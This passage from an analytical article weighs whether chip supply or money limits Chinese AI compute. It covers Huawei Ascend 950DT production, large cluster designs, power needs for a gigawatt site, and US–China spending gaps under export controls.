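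The optimists have a good case on inference. Epoch finds that the 950DT and the B300 offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and it projects that the bandwidth gap will shrink by more than half by 2028. Large systems also suit mixture-of-experts models, whose experts can be spread over many chips.

This argument is weaker for training. Huawei's coming 8,192-chip system links 64 chips in each rack, 16 racks in each group and eight groups in total. Neighbouring chips have fast connections, but distant ones share links that can become congested. Huawei has not published how fast data can move between the system's two halves, so outsiders cannot tell how well it would train a large model.

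More importantly, linking chips doesn't increase their number. Huawei's estimated 320,000 Ascend 950DTs for 2026 would fill only 39 of the 8,192-chip systems. More electricity can't make up for the shortage either. Live Trading News argues that energy will decide the contest, but it estimates that all the Ascends made since 2025 could use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity.

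Zhipu's reported site of about 1 gigawatt is to use only Chinese chips. Cunningham estimated 1.4 kilowatts per Ascend, and Live Trading News' figure for a 64-chip cabinet implies about 1.6, so a gigawatt could run roughly 640,000 to 700,000 chips. That many 950DTs would cost about $13 billion or more and would be twice the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Zhipu could fill part of the site with other brands or older Ascends. But unless Zhipu gets most of Huawei's output, the site will take several years to reach full capacity, however much land and power it has.

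### Whether money is short as well

Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. In December 2025 McGuire estimated that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and cited a Goldman projection of nine times by 2027. At Epoch's prices, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much calculation speed when spent on B300s as on 950DTs. A sevenfold gap in spending and a 3.4-fold gap in speed per dollar would together produce a 24-fold gap in compute, almost the same as Epoch's 25-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output. The match is partly a coincidence, since Nvidia sells worldwide and Huawei isn't China's only supplier. But it means that spending totals alone can't show whether China is short of chips or of money.

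McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less because they cannot get the chips, and events in 2026 support him. The 910C has sold out, buyers are queuing for the 950DT and the price of an H200 server has tripled. If money were the limit, Huawei would have unsold chips and prices would be falling.

The projection that McGuire cites also had Chinese investment staying largely flat, but Tencent invested about $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026, twice its total for 2025. Huawei expects to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in the whole year, according to Tom's Hardware. That figure may be low, since it averages only $8,000 for each of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch's estimate. But even at $20,000 each, all of Huawei's chips would cost $30 billion, and Tencent paid about $13 billion in advance for compute in the third quarter alone.

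American companies are also short of chips, despite their large budgets. CNAS (2026) reported in May that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, although the chip dates from 2023, and that executives blamed a lack of manufacturing capacity. Supply therefore limits how many chips more money can buy in both countries. The American limit is much higher, and TSMC can raise it with machines that SMIC is not allowed to buy.

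In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that export controls and limited capital both held back Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups. Unlike Tencent, a start-up such as Moonshot might need a state loan to bid for 50,000 Ascends. If it won them in 2026 or 2027, other Chinese buyers would get 50,000 fewer.
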